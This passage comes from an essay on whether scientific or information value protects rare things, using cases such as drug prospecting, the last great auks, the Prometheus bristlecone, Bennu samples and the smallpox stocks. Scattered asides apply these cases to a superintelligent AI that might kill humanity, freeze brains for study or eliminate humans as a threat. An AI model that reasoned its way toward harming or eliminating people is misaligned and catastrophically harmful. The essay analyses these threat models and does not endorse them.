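| Searches per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |
| Discounting | 10 times annual value | 11 times annual value | × 1.1 |

Together these multiply the value of a hectare by 344, though the last of them was a coding error. Allowing some regions to be richer than others multiplies the value by about 1.2, and searching them in the best order multiplies it by only another 1.04. Rausser and Small's own check also suggests that most of the best land's value didn't come from avoiding tests. If it had, that value should have risen much more when they raised the cost of a test tenfold, but it rose only to about $11,000 a hectare.

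The largest factor comes from leaving out every plant that grows outside the 18 regions. This removes most of the competing plants, but a drug company has no reason to ignore a useful plant just because it grows outside those regions. Costello and Ward acknowledge that knowledge could be worth more if it let researchers rule out most of the species on the list, because the remaining species would then have fewer substitutes.

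Neither team had defended its figures in detail, so Costello and Ward collected a range for each from published research and from laboratories. A typical estimate of the chance that a plant will lead to a drug was 1 in 10,000, much higher than in the original model. At that rate, about 25 of the 250,000 known plants would contain any given drug, and losing one of them would hardly matter. Their average estimate of the value of the richest region, which was now New Caledonia, was $1.23 a hectare. Using the most favourable figure in every range gave $300. When they assumed that some species were more promising than others and that companies tested the best ones first, the average for the richest land rose to $14. Prior knowledge therefore raises the value, but it remains far below the earlier estimate of $9,000.

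### What the land is worth for other things

A few dollars a hectare might protect land that nobody wants, but much of the threatened land has valuable uses. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, mention land in south-western Sri Lanka selling for tens of thousands of dollars a hectare, though limits on the sale of other plots may have inflated the price. According to the Breakthrough Institute article, land in California's almond-growing areas can sell for $25,000 an acre, about $62,000 a hectare. Rausser and Small's $9,000 would not have outbid those buyers, though it might have been enough for poorer farmland.

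A fairer test would also count the benefits to patients, which a drug company can't fully capture as profit. Simpson and Craft estimate that one more species is worth about $33,000 to society. That comes to $2,888 a hectare in western Ecuador but only $29 in California. They put the medical loss from the extinction of a quarter of all species at about $111 billion, or 0.4 per cent of what the world then produced in a year. They assume that new drugs mostly compete with existing ones, and they concede some merit in the objection that this comes close to assuming their conclusion. A cure for an untreatable disease could be worth far more. An agent that received all the benefits of a forest's drugs would have a much stronger reason to preserve the forest than Merck did, and in some places that reason might be strong enough.

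In *Mapping the Economic Costs and Benefits of Conservation*, Naidoo and Ricketts (2006) compared the costs and benefits of conserving each forest parcel in a reserve in eastern Paraguay. Forest covered 90 per cent of the reserve in 1973 but only 56 per cent in 2004, as smallholders, ranchers and soybean growers moved in. The researchers estimated what each remaining parcel would be worth as farmland, then valued five benefits of leaving it as forest. One was its value as a source of new drugs, which they estimated using the method of Simpson and his colleagues. Storing carbon was by far the most valuable benefit and outweighed farming in some areas. The other benefits exceeded the value of farming only in protected areas and indigenous reserves. In the protected core, the estimated value of farming was zero because nobody had cleared any forest there for 15 years, so that forest was already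 safe for other reasons.

A forest would become more valuable for drug research if most other forests disappeared. Costello and Ward calculate that if only the 150,371 plant species unique to the richest regions survived, the best land would be worth an average of $60 a hectare for this purpose. If only 62,500 survived, it would be worth $700 a hectare, or $3,000 on the more favourable assumptions. An agent that cared only about drugs could therefore have good reason to clear each forest in turn, and find the remaining ones worth keeping only after it had destroyed most of them.

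Redundancy is less of a problem for Musk's argument, which relies on there being only one humanity. But humanity's eight billion members are largely redundant as research subjects, so by the same arithmetic, an AI with several million people to study has little reason to keep one more.

### When the information is in a database

Finding a useful species can also end the need for the place it came from. The anti-cancer drug taxol first came from the Pacific yew, but by the late 1990s the Himalayan yew had become its main source. Rausser and Small report that Yellowstone National Park's hot springs attracted about twenty-five permits a year for collecting biological samples, partly because of their connection with PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. PCR uses an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. Manufacturers now make the enzyme in ordinary laboratory bacteria that carry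 the gene for it, so they could continue if the springs dried up.

Governments negotiating under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on wild species, use the term *digital sequence information* for genetic data in databases, although they have never agreed on its exact scope. A researcher who downloads a gene sequence can order the DNA from a manufacturer and put it into yeast or bacteria without visiting the forest where the species lives. Anyone can copy the sequence for almost nothing. It is an imperfect substitute for the organism, because a genome does not always reveal what chemicals the organism makes, and no genome is available for a species that nobody has collected. For many commercial purposes, though, companies no longer need the forest once a collector has taken a sample and a laboratory has sequenced it.

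This was a problem for countries that had hoped to charge for access to their forests, since a company using a database didn't need to ask them. In February 2025 governments launched the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that profit from genetic data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. A company can keep using the data even if it doesn't contribute and even if the forest is gone. Its need for information no longer gives it a reason to pay, so the fund has to rely on appeals to fairness or on national laws.

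## Rare specimens that are damaged or killed for study

Scientific value can lead people to sample destructively, but it can also lead them to put strict limits on such sampling. A collector can take leaves from a rainforest for a drug company without noticeably harming the forest. But a nineteenth-century zoologist who wanted a bird for a museum usually had to kill it, and the rarer the species, the more museums and private collectors wanted one. In other cases, scientists have locked material away for decades because they expected to learn more from it later.

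### The last great auks

The great auk was a flightless seabird that once bred around the North Atlantic in huge numbers. Sailors and traders killed it for meat, oil and feathers, and by 1800 few were left on the American side. As the bird became scarce, collectors began to want its skins and eggs. In 1830 volcanic activity sank a rocky islet off Iceland where many of the survivors nested. Others nested on Eldey, a nearby rock with one usable ledge, where hunters took sixteen birds one year and twenty-four the next, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

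By 1844, nobody had recorded the capture of a great auk for three years. *An ‛Aukward’ Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Carl Siemsen, a merchant who wanted skins, commissioned a boat to look for any remaining birds. In early June the crew found a pair on a ledge with a single egg. They killed both birds, the last great auks reliably recorded alive, and left the egg, which was cracked. The expedition's leader sold the bodies to someone other than Siemsen, and an apothecary in Reykjavik skinned them and sent the skins and organs to Denmark.

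The crew were not doing research, although museums were among the customers for skins. They also had little reason to think they might be ending a species. Pálsson explains in *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction* that most people at the time, including scholars, believed species could not go extinct. People handling the trade in Denmark kept such poor records of the two skins that experts spent more than a century trying to find them.

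Hunters had already done most of the damage to the great auk. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, examined DNA from 41 birds and found no sign of a decline before intensive hunting began around 1500. They also simulated the hunting, using assumptions that favoured the bird's survival. If hunters each year killed a number equal to 10.5 per cent of the original population and took 5 per cent of the eggs, the species died out within 350 years in every run. For a population of two million, that means 210,000 birds killed a year, whereas museums today hold about 80 skins in total.

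The Eldey pair may not have been the last great auks. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) grades historical sightings by reliability and estimates that the species survived until about 1851 in the north-east Atlantic and 1860 in the north-west, though the margins of error overlap. The killings on Eldey did not cause the bird's decline, but they probably removed one of the last chances to save it. Great auks could live in captivity, and the Danish scholar Ole Worm kept one in the seventeenth century. Père David's deer escaped extinction only because people kept captive herds.

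Scarcity put the great auks in more danger because it raised the price of a dead bird and nobody owned the colony. A merchant who spared the pair would only have left them for the next merchant. By contrast, a drug company that owned the last few forests would have had more reason to keep each one as the others disappeared.

In 1858 the British naturalists John Wolley and Alfred Newton went to Iceland to look for the bird. They hired a man to search another skerry, under a contract that required him to take the bird if he found only one. If he found more, he was to take no more than half, up to a limit of eight. Newton wrote in 1861 that if the species still existed somewhere, its extinction "must speedily follow on its rediscovery". He later helped draft laws protecting birds.

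The contract's rule for a single bird is partly defensible. The last member of a species cannot breed, so sparing it cannot save the species, while a specimen preserves a record and perhaps some DNA. But this reasoning only works if the collector knows that there are no others, and collectors rarely know that.

### The Guadalupe caracara

Guadalupe Island, off the Pacific coast of Mexico, had its own species of caracara, a scavenging falcon. BirdLife International's *Guadalupe Caracara Caracara lutosa* (2025) attributes the bird's extinction to persecution by settlers. Collectors also killed many, and the species might have survived if they had not.

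Abbott's *Closing History of the Guadalupe Caracara* lists 37 recorded specimens obtained by five people. Edward Palmer, a professional collector, took 24 of them in 1875. An acquaintance recalled half a century later that Palmer had known the bird was dying out. In the late 1890s a goat hunter named Harry Drent found seven caracaras, caught four alive and brought them to San Diego. He turned down $100 for the four because he expected the Smithsonian to pay more. A member of the local natural history society wanted to buy and rear a pair but could not afford them. The birds soon died, and witnesses disagreed about how.

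Rollo Beck, another collector, landed on the island on 1 December 1900. Eleven caracaras flew towards him. He shot nine and fired at the other two, which escaped. He assumed there were plenty more because the birds were so tame and he had seen them so soon after arriving. He later thought he had probably killed the last of them, though BirdLife International dates the last record to 1903. CITES's *CoP16 Prop 14*, a proposal under the treaty on trade in endangered species, reports that counts after Palmer's time never exceeded a dozen birds. If those counts were right, Beck shot most of the species that afternoon. The proposal also says that scientific collectors likely hastened the decline.

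Beck misjudged how many caracaras were left. If they had been abundant, killing nine would have done the species almost no harm, and he could always have come back for more. An agent has no reason to delay an irreversible act if it doesn't realize the act is irreversible. A superintelligence would presumably count more carefully, but an accurate count doesn't always stop a collector. Palmer apparently knew the bird was disappearing and took two dozen anyway. Rarity gives a collector reason to take specimens quickly if he expects settlers to kill the remaining birds.

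The skins were less permanent than they must have seemed, and a collection can't replace its losses the way a living population can. The San Francisco fire of 1906 destroyed the California Academy of Sciences' excellent series of caracaras, along with the accompanying records. A museum in Tokyo apparently lost its only specimen in the earthquake of 1923.

### Felling a tree to count its rings

Bristlecone pines grow slowly on high, dry mountains in the western United States, and some live for thousands of years. The widths of their rings record good and bad growing seasons. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student, was using old trees to date glacial deposits on Wheeler Peak in Nevada. With the Forest Service's permission, he had one of the larger pines cut down, a tree local mountaineers called Prometheus. Currey (1965), in *An Ancient Bristlecone Pine Stand in Eastern Nevada*, reported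 4,844 rings and estimated that the tree was about 4,900 years old, older than any other tree known at the time.

Researchers normally date a living tree by drilling out a core, a cylinder of wood no wider than a drinking straw, which does the tree little harm. Nobody is sure why Currey didn't just take a core. The National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story* gives several versions, in which his drill broke or was too short, he did not know how to core so large a tree, or he wanted a full cross-section. High Country News' *Why a scientist cut down the oldest living tree* adds that he hoped to refute the claim that the oldest bristlecones grew only in California's White Mountains. Currey believed the tree was well over 4,000 years old, but he didn't learn that it held the age record until he counted the rings. In Collectors Weekly's *Read My Rings* (2012), a Forest Service scientist says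 that people then thought of trees as a renewable resource, and that this one had not seemed special.

The felling killed Prometheus, which might have lived for another thousand years, but it is harder to say how much information was lost. Almost everything that can be learned about past climates from a tree is in its wood, and bristlecone wood lasts extremely well. Currey noted that many of the dead trees on the mountain had resisted decay nearly as well as the living ones, and might extend the record to before 5,000 years ago. Those dead trunks were a good reason to leave a living tree alone. But the wood's durability also meant that Prometheus had little information value as a living tree, even to someone who knew its age. It would have added about one ring a year, and the rings of neighbouring trees would have held a record of the same weather.

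Researchers had cut down a few other bristlecones before 1965, and nobody had complained. High Country News attributes most of the outcry over Prometheus to the discovery that it had been the oldest known living thing in the world. The anger helped campaigners who wanted the Park Service to take over the mountain, and in 1986 Great Basin National Park opened with the pines as one of its main attractions. Bristlecones on federal land now have legal protection, largely because people were moved by the trees' age rather than by a wish to study their rings.

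### The argument over collecting

In April 2014 *Science* published a letter in which Ben Minteer and three colleagues asked field biologists to reconsider how they confirm that a species exists. Biologists usually kill an animal and preserve it as a *voucher specimen*, which other researchers can examine to check the identification. Minteer and his colleagues argued that this can add to the risk of extinction when a population is small and isolated, as populations of newly rediscovered species often are. They said collectors had played a part in several past extinctions, and proposed using high-resolution photographs, sound recordings and nonlethal samples instead.

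More than a hundred scientists, many of them from museums, signed a reply led by the ichthyologist Luiz Rocha. They said that researchers take very few animals compared with other threats, and that photographs and recordings often cannot distinguish similar species. They also argued that specimens can help answer questions nobody has asked yet. For example, old eggs collected for other reasons helped to show that the pesticide DDT was thinning the shells of wild birds. Minteer, Collins and Puschendorf (2014) answered them in the same issue, in *Specimen collection*.

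The two sides were partly talking about different situations. The great auk supports the museum scientists' case, since food and feather hunters killed far more birds than collectors did. The caracara supports Minteer's, because Beck shot nine of eleven birds, a loss that would not have mattered in a population of a million. Photographs would have been a poor substitute because they contain no DNA, though a few dropped feathers might have been enough. The case for collecting specimens is strong when animals are plentiful and weakest when they are rare, which is also when specimens are most prized.

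### Material held back for later methods

Museum curators face a smaller version of the collector's choice, because many tests use up part of the specimen. In 2017, for example, Thomas and colleagues compared DNA from the organs of the Eldey pair of great auks with DNA from five mounted skins, and matched the male to a bird in Brussels. They suspected that the female was in Cincinnati. Cincinnati Museum Center's *Mystery Solved* (2025) describes how staff drilled through the base of their mounted bird to reach the underside of its foot, and cut off a sliver with a scalpel. DNA from the sliver matched DNA from the female's organs.

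Nobody in 1844 could have planned for this test, which depended on someone having kept more than seemed necessary. The female's oesophagus yielded poor DNA, so the researchers had to use her heart. The later study of great auk bones also shows that testing too early can waste material. Of the 66 bones that produced any sequence data, only 35 gave usable results. Better methods might one day have recovered more from the rest.

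Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and NASA left some of it sealed so that researchers could later study it with instruments that did not yet exist. In 2022 the agency opened a tube that the crew of Apollo 17 had sealed under vacuum on the Moon fifty years earlier.

NASA has set a stricter rule for the asteroid Bennu. A spacecraft returned 121.6 grams of Bennu in 2023, and NASA is to preserve at least 70 per cent of that, or about 85 grams, for further research, including by future generations. Pando, Lunning and Davidson explain in *Requesting Asteroid Bennu Samples from the NASA OSIRIS-REx Curation Laboratory* that scientists who want some of the rest must justify the quantity they request and describe what their tests will do to it. A panel of experts then allocates a limited mass in each round. NASA staff do nearly all the cutting and polishing. Applicants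 can ask the curators not to X-ray a particle before sending it, because the scan might spoil the sample for some experiments.

A simple model shows why an agent might hold back so much. Suppose that what researchers learn from a sample rises with the square root of the amount they use, so that the first gram teaches them more than the tenth. Suppose also that later methods will extract *k* times as much from the same amount, after allowing for the delay. If researchers use a fraction *f* now and the rest later, the total is:

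√f + k√(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 1/(1 + k²). If later methods are worth one and a half times as much, researchers should use about 31 per cent now and keep 69 per cent, which is close to the Bennu rule. If they are so impatient that they value later results half as much, they should use 80 per cent now. Keeping everything is rarely the best choice, partly because early results help researchers decide what to look for next.

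Archaeologists have had to ration old bones for similar reasons. Laboratories can often recover the most DNA from the dense bone around the inner ear, but they may have to drill into a skull to reach it. In 2019 Albína Pálsdóttir and colleagues warned in *Not a limitless resource* that destructive sampling of animal bones from archaeological sites had grown much faster than efforts to collect and curate them, and set out guidelines for laboratories, museums and journals. An international group of researchers published rules for human remains in *Nature* in 2021. These require researchers to make a detailed plan before any study begins, do as little damage as possible, and consult people who have a stake in the remains, some of which collectors took from colonised peoples. Neither set of rules reserves a fixed share, as NASA does. In at least one case, waiting has made drilling unnecessary.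 In 2023 a team in Leipzig recovered human DNA from a Stone Age deer-tooth pendant by warming it in a liquid.

Nobody can get more of Bennu without another space mission or excavate a second copy of a particular skull, and instruments for studying both keep improving. The material is also worth little for anything else, so NASA gives up almost nothing by keeping 85 grams of asteroid dust in a cabinet. Because NASA controls who gets the dust, a laboratory that waits does not lose its share to a quicker rival. The great auks on Eldey were also irreplaceable, and biologists have since learned to extract far more from a bird than anyone could in 1844, but whoever reached the auks first could sell their skins for good money.

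Rationing also protects only the material, not the animal it came from. Staff in Cincinnati were careful to remove only a sliver from the foot of a bird that hunters had killed for its skin. Turchin asks for much the same treatment when he suggests, as a fallback, that an AI that kills humanity should at least freeze people's brains. If that AI followed NASA's rules, it could leave 70 per cent of the brains untouched for later study and never revive anyone.

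## The last stocks of smallpox virus

The United States and Russia also keep samples of *variola virus*, which causes smallpox, in high-security freezers for research. Unlike stored asteroid dust, the virus could still infect people if it got out. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) gives an estimate of 300 million deaths from smallpox in the twentieth century alone.

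Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* describes how governments deliberately eliminated the disease at low cost. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, where member states set policy for the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated. The virus then remained only in laboratories. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held it in 1975, but that WHO had reduced the number to two by 1984, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

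### Thirty years of postponement

In 1986, a WHO expert committee pointed out that laboratories could keep copies of the virus's genes for future study instead of the virus itself. In September 1994, all ten members of the committee voted to destroy the virus. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that they thought the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits of research, especially since scientists had alternatives to the live virus.

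The Assembly accepted this advice in 1996 and, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*, chose 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the virus. A month before the deadline, it postponed this. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), the new resolution allowed "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest so that research could continue. In 2002 the Assembly extended the permission again, on condition that the research had definite aims and time limits. In 2011, after a discussion that the newspaper Dawn called "stormy", it reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed but left the date open until crucial research was complete.

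In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for work on smallpox and on mpox, a related disease formerly called monkeypox. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists the next review for 2029 "or sooner as needed". A 2025 WHO progress report recommends more research and proposes no date for destroying the virus.

### What the live virus is still for

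The best argument for keeping the virus is that researchers can use it to test drugs. A smallpox outbreak could be devastating because countries no longer vaccinate the public, and doctors would want medicines for people who had already caught the disease. Since eradication, researchers have had no patients on whom to try a new drug, so they have to rely on animals and laboratory tests.

Related viruses can replace variola in much of this research. In July 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. The US National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) explains that the main evidence came from monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, with supporting evidence from variola. But the viruses in this family differ most in genes thought to affect how they interact with the body's defences, so a drug that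 stops rabbitpox might not stop every strain of variola. The FDA has since asked for tests of tecovirimat against a wider range of variola strains, and these tests require the live virus.

Vaccines depend less on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Manufacturers make smallpox vaccine from vaccinia, a milder relative, and could continue to do so if every sample of variola disappeared. Developers of newer vaccines have used variola mainly to check that the immune response works against it. For diagnostic tests, DNA and proteins from the virus may be enough.

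Expert groups have disagreed about how long the list of uses should be. The table compares a 2009 review by the US Institute of Medicine with the views of WHO's advisory committee at two of its meetings:

| Is live virus necessary for... | Institute of Medicine, 2009 | WHO committee, 2018 | WHO committee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs? | Yes, in the final stages before approval | Yes (majority view) | Yes |
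| Vaccines? | Only for types that leave no mark on the skin | Not beyond studies already approved (majority view) | Yes |
| Diagnostic tests? | No | Members divided | Yes |
| Sequencing genomes? | No, if samples contain enough DNA | Not asked | Yes, to finish the remaining strains |

In 2018 the committee was close to having only one reason left to keep the virus. WHO's *根除天花* ("Smallpox Eradication", 2024) explains why the committee took a broader view in 2023. Immunity to smallpox was fading worldwide, more people had weakened immune systems, and a global mpox outbreak had begun in 2022. Some mpox patients on long courses of tecovirimat had developed resistant infections. The Russian drug NIOCH-14 works similarly, so virus resistant to one drug might resist both, and a third drug had safety problems. The committee therefore wanted more drugs, as well as vaccines with fewer side effects.

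The case for another drug is convincing, since a treatment that fails in long illnesses needs a backup. The rest of the longer list is less convincing. In 2022 the same committee had recommended completing the genome sequences without growing more virus, and in November 2024 it advised minimal use of live virus in diagnostics.

Years earlier, campaigners at People's Health Movement had complained about this pattern in *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, objecting that a 2011 review had found the research programme nearly finished, yet the number of projects was rising. The committee exists to supervise the programme, which may make it slow to declare the work complete. But the delay also helped health services when mpox spread in 2022, because they already had a vaccine and a drug from smallpox research. They would have been less likely to have these if governments had lost interest in 1999.

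### The case for destroying it

Opponents of retention have long argued that the main research is done. Asher cites a 2010 review for WHO that found the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* likewise describes the approved research as largely complete. It adds that hostile states might treat American and Russian possession of smallpox as an excuse to develop their own biological weapons.

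An accident or a theft could also release the virus. In September 2019 an explosion during repairs at VECTOR started a fire and injured one person, as Firstpost (2019) reported. Russian officials said the room contained no biological material. WHO inspects both sites every two years, and WHO (2026) found nothing at the CDC that required immediate correction. Good inspections make a release less likely but can't rule it out, and an outbreak could spread far beyond the two countries that chose to keep the virus.

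### How published genomes changed both arguments

Scientists have published complete variola genomes, which can partly substitute for the live virus. Researchers can use them to design tests, compare strains and look for mutations that might cause drug resistance. Having the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus helped laboratories develop tests and vaccines quickly during the pandemic. This supports destroying the remaining smallpox stocks, because researchers need the live virus for less of their work when they can use its genome instead.

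But laboratories can now recreate a virus from its genome. The National Academies conclude that destroying the known collections would no longer eliminate the threat of smallpox. People who want to keep the virus use this to argue for developing more drugs and testing them on the virus itself. Weinstein (2011) makes this argument in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, and also claims that immunologists still have much to learn from variola about how viruses manipulate human defences.

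A simple model shows how these effects compete. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an outbreak from the two official stocks, and *b* the chance of one from anywhere else, such as a forgotten vial or a recreated virus. Suppose an outbreak would do damage *D*, and further research on live virus would reduce that damage by a fraction *s*. If governments destroy the stocks, they can expect to lose *bD* a year. If they keep them, they can expect to lose (a + b)(1 − s)D once the research has succeeded. Keeping the stocks is better when:

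s > a / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the official stocks' share of the total risk. If they were the only possible source of an outbreak, that share would be 1 and no research could justify keeping them. If other sources made up nine-tenths of the risk, research would justify keeping the stocks if it reduced the damage by more than 10 per cent. Published genomes raise *b*, which favours keeping the virus. But they also lower *s*, which favours destroying it, because they let scientists do more without live virus and *s* counts only what live virus adds. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities, so experts who agree on the biology can still disagree about whether to keep the stocks.

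The possibility of recreating the virus also weakens the argument from option value, because it makes destroying the stocks less final than it looked in 1986. Governments that later regretted destroying them could recreate the virus, but they would first have to change the rules. According to *Smallpox eradication* (WHO, 2019), WHO's recommendations prohibit any attempt to produce live variola from DNA, and allow only the two official centres to hold more than 20 per cent of the genome.

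### How much of this is about science

In 2011, Dawn reported that the United States and Russia, the two countries that hold the virus, wanted to keep their samples while others wanted them destroyed. If scientific value were the only reason to keep the virus, countries without it would probably be about as keen to do so, at least if everyone shared the results. The two holders may have larger defence programmes and fear an attack more. Other countries also share the risk of an accident without controlling the samples.

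Distrust probably matters a good deal. Before the Assembly met in 2014, The Independent suggested that tension over Ukraine would increase each side's suspicion that the other might secretly keep some virus. A vial is easy to hide, and VECTOR worked on biological weapons in Soviet times. A government that destroyed its own stock while its rival cheated would lose its means of testing drugs against the virus. In the model, distrust raises *b* and so makes the research look more valuable. The scientific and strategic motives are hard to separate because much of what the two governments want to learn is how to survive an attack with the virus.

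There is less evidence that either state keeps smallpox as a deterrent in the strict sense, to threaten retaliation. *Development of Smallpox Antibody Testing and Surveillance Following Smallpox Vaccination* says the virus was kept because of fear of bioterrorism, which is a defensive motive. Stockpiles of vaccines and drugs might discourage an attacker, but the frozen virus contributes only by helping scientists develop those vaccines and drugs.

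Inertia also helps explain why the stocks still exist, because another postponement is nearly always the easiest thing to agree on. The Assembly has said that it wants consensus on a destruction date, so either holder can easily prevent one from being set. A farmer gains land or money by clearing a forest, but nobody gains either by destroying the vials, which take up little space and have no other legitimate use.

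Curiosity about the virus for its own sake seems to have had little influence on decisions to keep it. The 1999 resolution allowed research on how smallpox causes disease, and the National Academies see merit in such work even without an obvious use in an emergency. But the Institute of Medicine's 2009 review judged that using live virus to learn about human physiology and immunity was "not essential", and WHO now justifies keeping the virus on the grounds of preparedness for smallpox and mpox. Without the fear of an outbreak, the virus would probably have been destroyed by the 1999 deadline. Information from studying it is valuable largely because the virus is dangerous, and would be less valuable if that danger disappeared or if doctors had enough good drugs.

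### A sample under guard

Scientific value has helped to preserve the smallpox virus for more than four decades, but only as a confined sample. WHO must approve each project in advance, and researchers may handle live virus only in maximum-containment laboratories at the two sites that store it. Smallpox no longer spreads among people, so researchers cannot study the disease in new patients. Governments accepted that loss without much difficulty to eliminate the disease, and an AI that regarded humans as a threat might make a similar choice about them.

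Scientific value has not protected every specimen of the virus. In June 2014, staff at an American government facility in Maryland found forgotten vials, six of which contained live variola. Scientists at the CDC sequenced the virus and identified three known strains and one previously unrecorded strain. They kept the sequences but destroyed all six specimens, including the new strain, in front of WHO witnesses.

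## Peoples studied by anthropologists while their land was taken

American anthropologists of the late nineteenth century studied Native American societies and, unlike governments that stored smallpox virus, had no good reason to want what they studied gone. But many of them expected these societies to disappear, so they recorded as much as they could of their languages and customs, a practice that Jacob Gruber named *salvage ethnography* in 1970. Gruber wrote that its aim was not to hold back the advance of civilization but to "preserve that which was about to be destroyed", a line that Vollgraff quotes in a review of a book on German ethnology. Gruber also thought that the expected loss of Native peoples made anthropologists value them more, according to a book excerpt on the history website Bunk. Collectors had also valued the great auk more because it was rare, but this did not lead them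 to protect it.

### A government bureau for recording Native Americans

In 1879 Congress created the US Geological Survey and, in the same bill, provided for the Smithsonian Institution to finish the ethnological work of an earlier survey of the West. The project grew into the Bureau of American Ethnology. John Wesley Powell, the explorer who had led the earlier survey, directed the Bureau until he died in 1902. According to Fowler and Fowler's *John Wesley Powell's Anthropological Fieldwork*, he had spent the winter of 1868–69 camped near a band of Ute in Colorado, learning their language in the evenings. On later trips he collected vocabularies, myths and kinship terms from many peoples of Utah, Nevada and northern Arizona.

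The Bureau did the same work on a much larger scale. Powell wanted it to sort all the Native languages of North America into families. Its first annual report, published in 1881, included his essays on language and mythology, and Pilling's *Catalogue of Linguistic Manuscripts in the Library of the Bureau of Ethnology* took some 25 pages to list the manuscripts the Bureau already held. Northwest Anthropology's *Bureau of American Ethnology* describes a staff of amateurs and trained scholars, including the Native ethnologists J. N. B. Hewitt and Francis La Flesche. The Bureau merged into another Smithsonian department in 1965, but its papers survive in the National Anthropological Archives.

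Some of the early records are misleading. In 1873 Powell's photographer took pictures of Southern Paiute women in dresses that Powell had collected from the Ute of another region. Powell wanted to sell the pictures in the East, where customers expected Indians to look a certain way. Other photographs from the same trip show authentic details that anthropologists have found useful. But someone who had only the pictures, and no Paiute to ask, could easily have mistaken the dresses for Paiute clothing.

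Powell recommended removing Native peoples from their land. In testimony to a congressional committee, printed in *Indians West of the Rocky Mountains*, he proposed moving the peoples of seven reservations onto four, which would free a large area of land. The plan would cost about $200,000 more than the government was then spending on them, though he expected the cost to fall after a few years. He wanted officials to build houses and refuse to issue tents, because people with tents could keep moving about the country. He also said that many Indians were begging for land that white men could not take from them, so he may have believed he was helping.

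In 1880 John Wesley Powell wrote to Senator Henry Teller, who soon afterwards became Secretary of the Interior, that a tribe that gave up its land also gave up its gods and the graves of its ancestors, "everything most sacred to Indian society". He counted this in favour of removing tribes from their land, which he called the first step in civilizing them. Yet in 1878, as Edge Effects' *John Wesley Powell’s Settler-Colonial Vision for the West* recounts, he had warned the government that his field of research was "speedily narrowing" and that within a very few years nobody would be able to study Indians in their original condition except from written history. Powell treated this as a reason to speed up the research, but not to slow down removal.

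Powell even expected the research to make removal work better. If officials knew which peoples spoke related languages and got on well, they could settle them together with less risk of conflict. He suggested that one valley in Utah could hold all the Utes of Utah and Colorado along with two neighbouring peoples. The research had instrumental value to the government partly because it would help officials take the land. Powell's successor as director, William Henry Holmes, did not expect Native Americans to survive as a people. The Canyon Country Zephyr quotes his prediction of "the complete absorption or blotting out of the red race", by violence if peaceful mixing failed.

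The Bureau is an imperfect test of how an optimizer would behave, because its staff did not control the land. Settlers, railroads and mining companies wanted it, and Congress gave it to them. An anthropologist who valued a living society more than any record of it could not have stopped them. Powell is a closer test, since he advised Congress about the land as well as running the research. He thought it was urgent to record a way of life that he was willing to sacrifice.

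### Ethnologists who defended the people they studied

Some of Powell's staff took the other side. In 1879 Frank Hamilton Cushing went to live with the Zuni of New Mexico, who adopted him and admitted him to one of their priestly societies. According to HistoryNet, he then helped to block a scheme by Senator John Logan of Illinois to take Zuni land. Logan was a powerful enemy, and in 1884 Powell gave in to political pressure and recalled Cushing to Washington. The Zuni still benefited from Cushing's help, but he also published accounts of their secret rituals. When he died in 1900 after swallowing a fish bone, some Zuni thought it was a punishment for publishing them.

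James Mooney, another Bureau ethnologist, defended a religion whose followers ate peyote, a small cactus containing the hallucinogen mescaline, at all-night ceremonies. Mooney attended several in Oklahoma and in 1891 wrote the first description of one. Many officials and missionaries wanted to ban peyote, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the agency that ran the reservations, eventually ordered Mooney off the Kiowa reservation, according to Daily Kos' *Indians 101 Suppressing Peyote in 1918*.

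In February 1918 a House committee held hearings on banning peyote. Baker (2006), in *The 1918 U.S. Congressional Hearings on Peyote*, shows that Native witnesses disagreed. La Flesche, who was Omaha, said that the new religion kept people away from alcohol. The Yankton writer Zitkala-Sa called peyote alcohol's twin brother and asked why years of study by ethnologists should matter to anyone whose family was in danger from peyote. Mooney tried to discredit her by pointing out that in a newspaper picture she wore a southern tribe's dress, a Navajo man's belt and a fan that only men carried. Mooney worked for the Bureau, whose founder had himself sold photographs of Paiute women in Ute dresses.

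The House passed the bill but the Senate rejected it. *The Cactus and the Anthropologist* (2019) counts eleven federal bills against peyote between 1916 and 1937, all of which failed, and gives anthropologists part of the credit. Mooney also encouraged the religion's leaders to incorporate as a church, which they did in 1918. But they had already been winning without him. In 1907, for example, three worshippers had their convictions overturned because the law they were charged under banned the mescal bean, a different plant.

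Mooney kept studying peyote for the rest of his life, so scientific interest may have influenced him. But he also believed that the religion united peoples whom the government had uprooted and crowded together, which is a reason to care about the worshippers themselves. Cushing had become a member of the society he defended. Both men came for information and then formed attachments, which not every researcher does. Powell had also spent years among the people he studied, and he still recommended removal. Neither Cushing nor Mooney reversed a removal that had already happened.

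### Ishi

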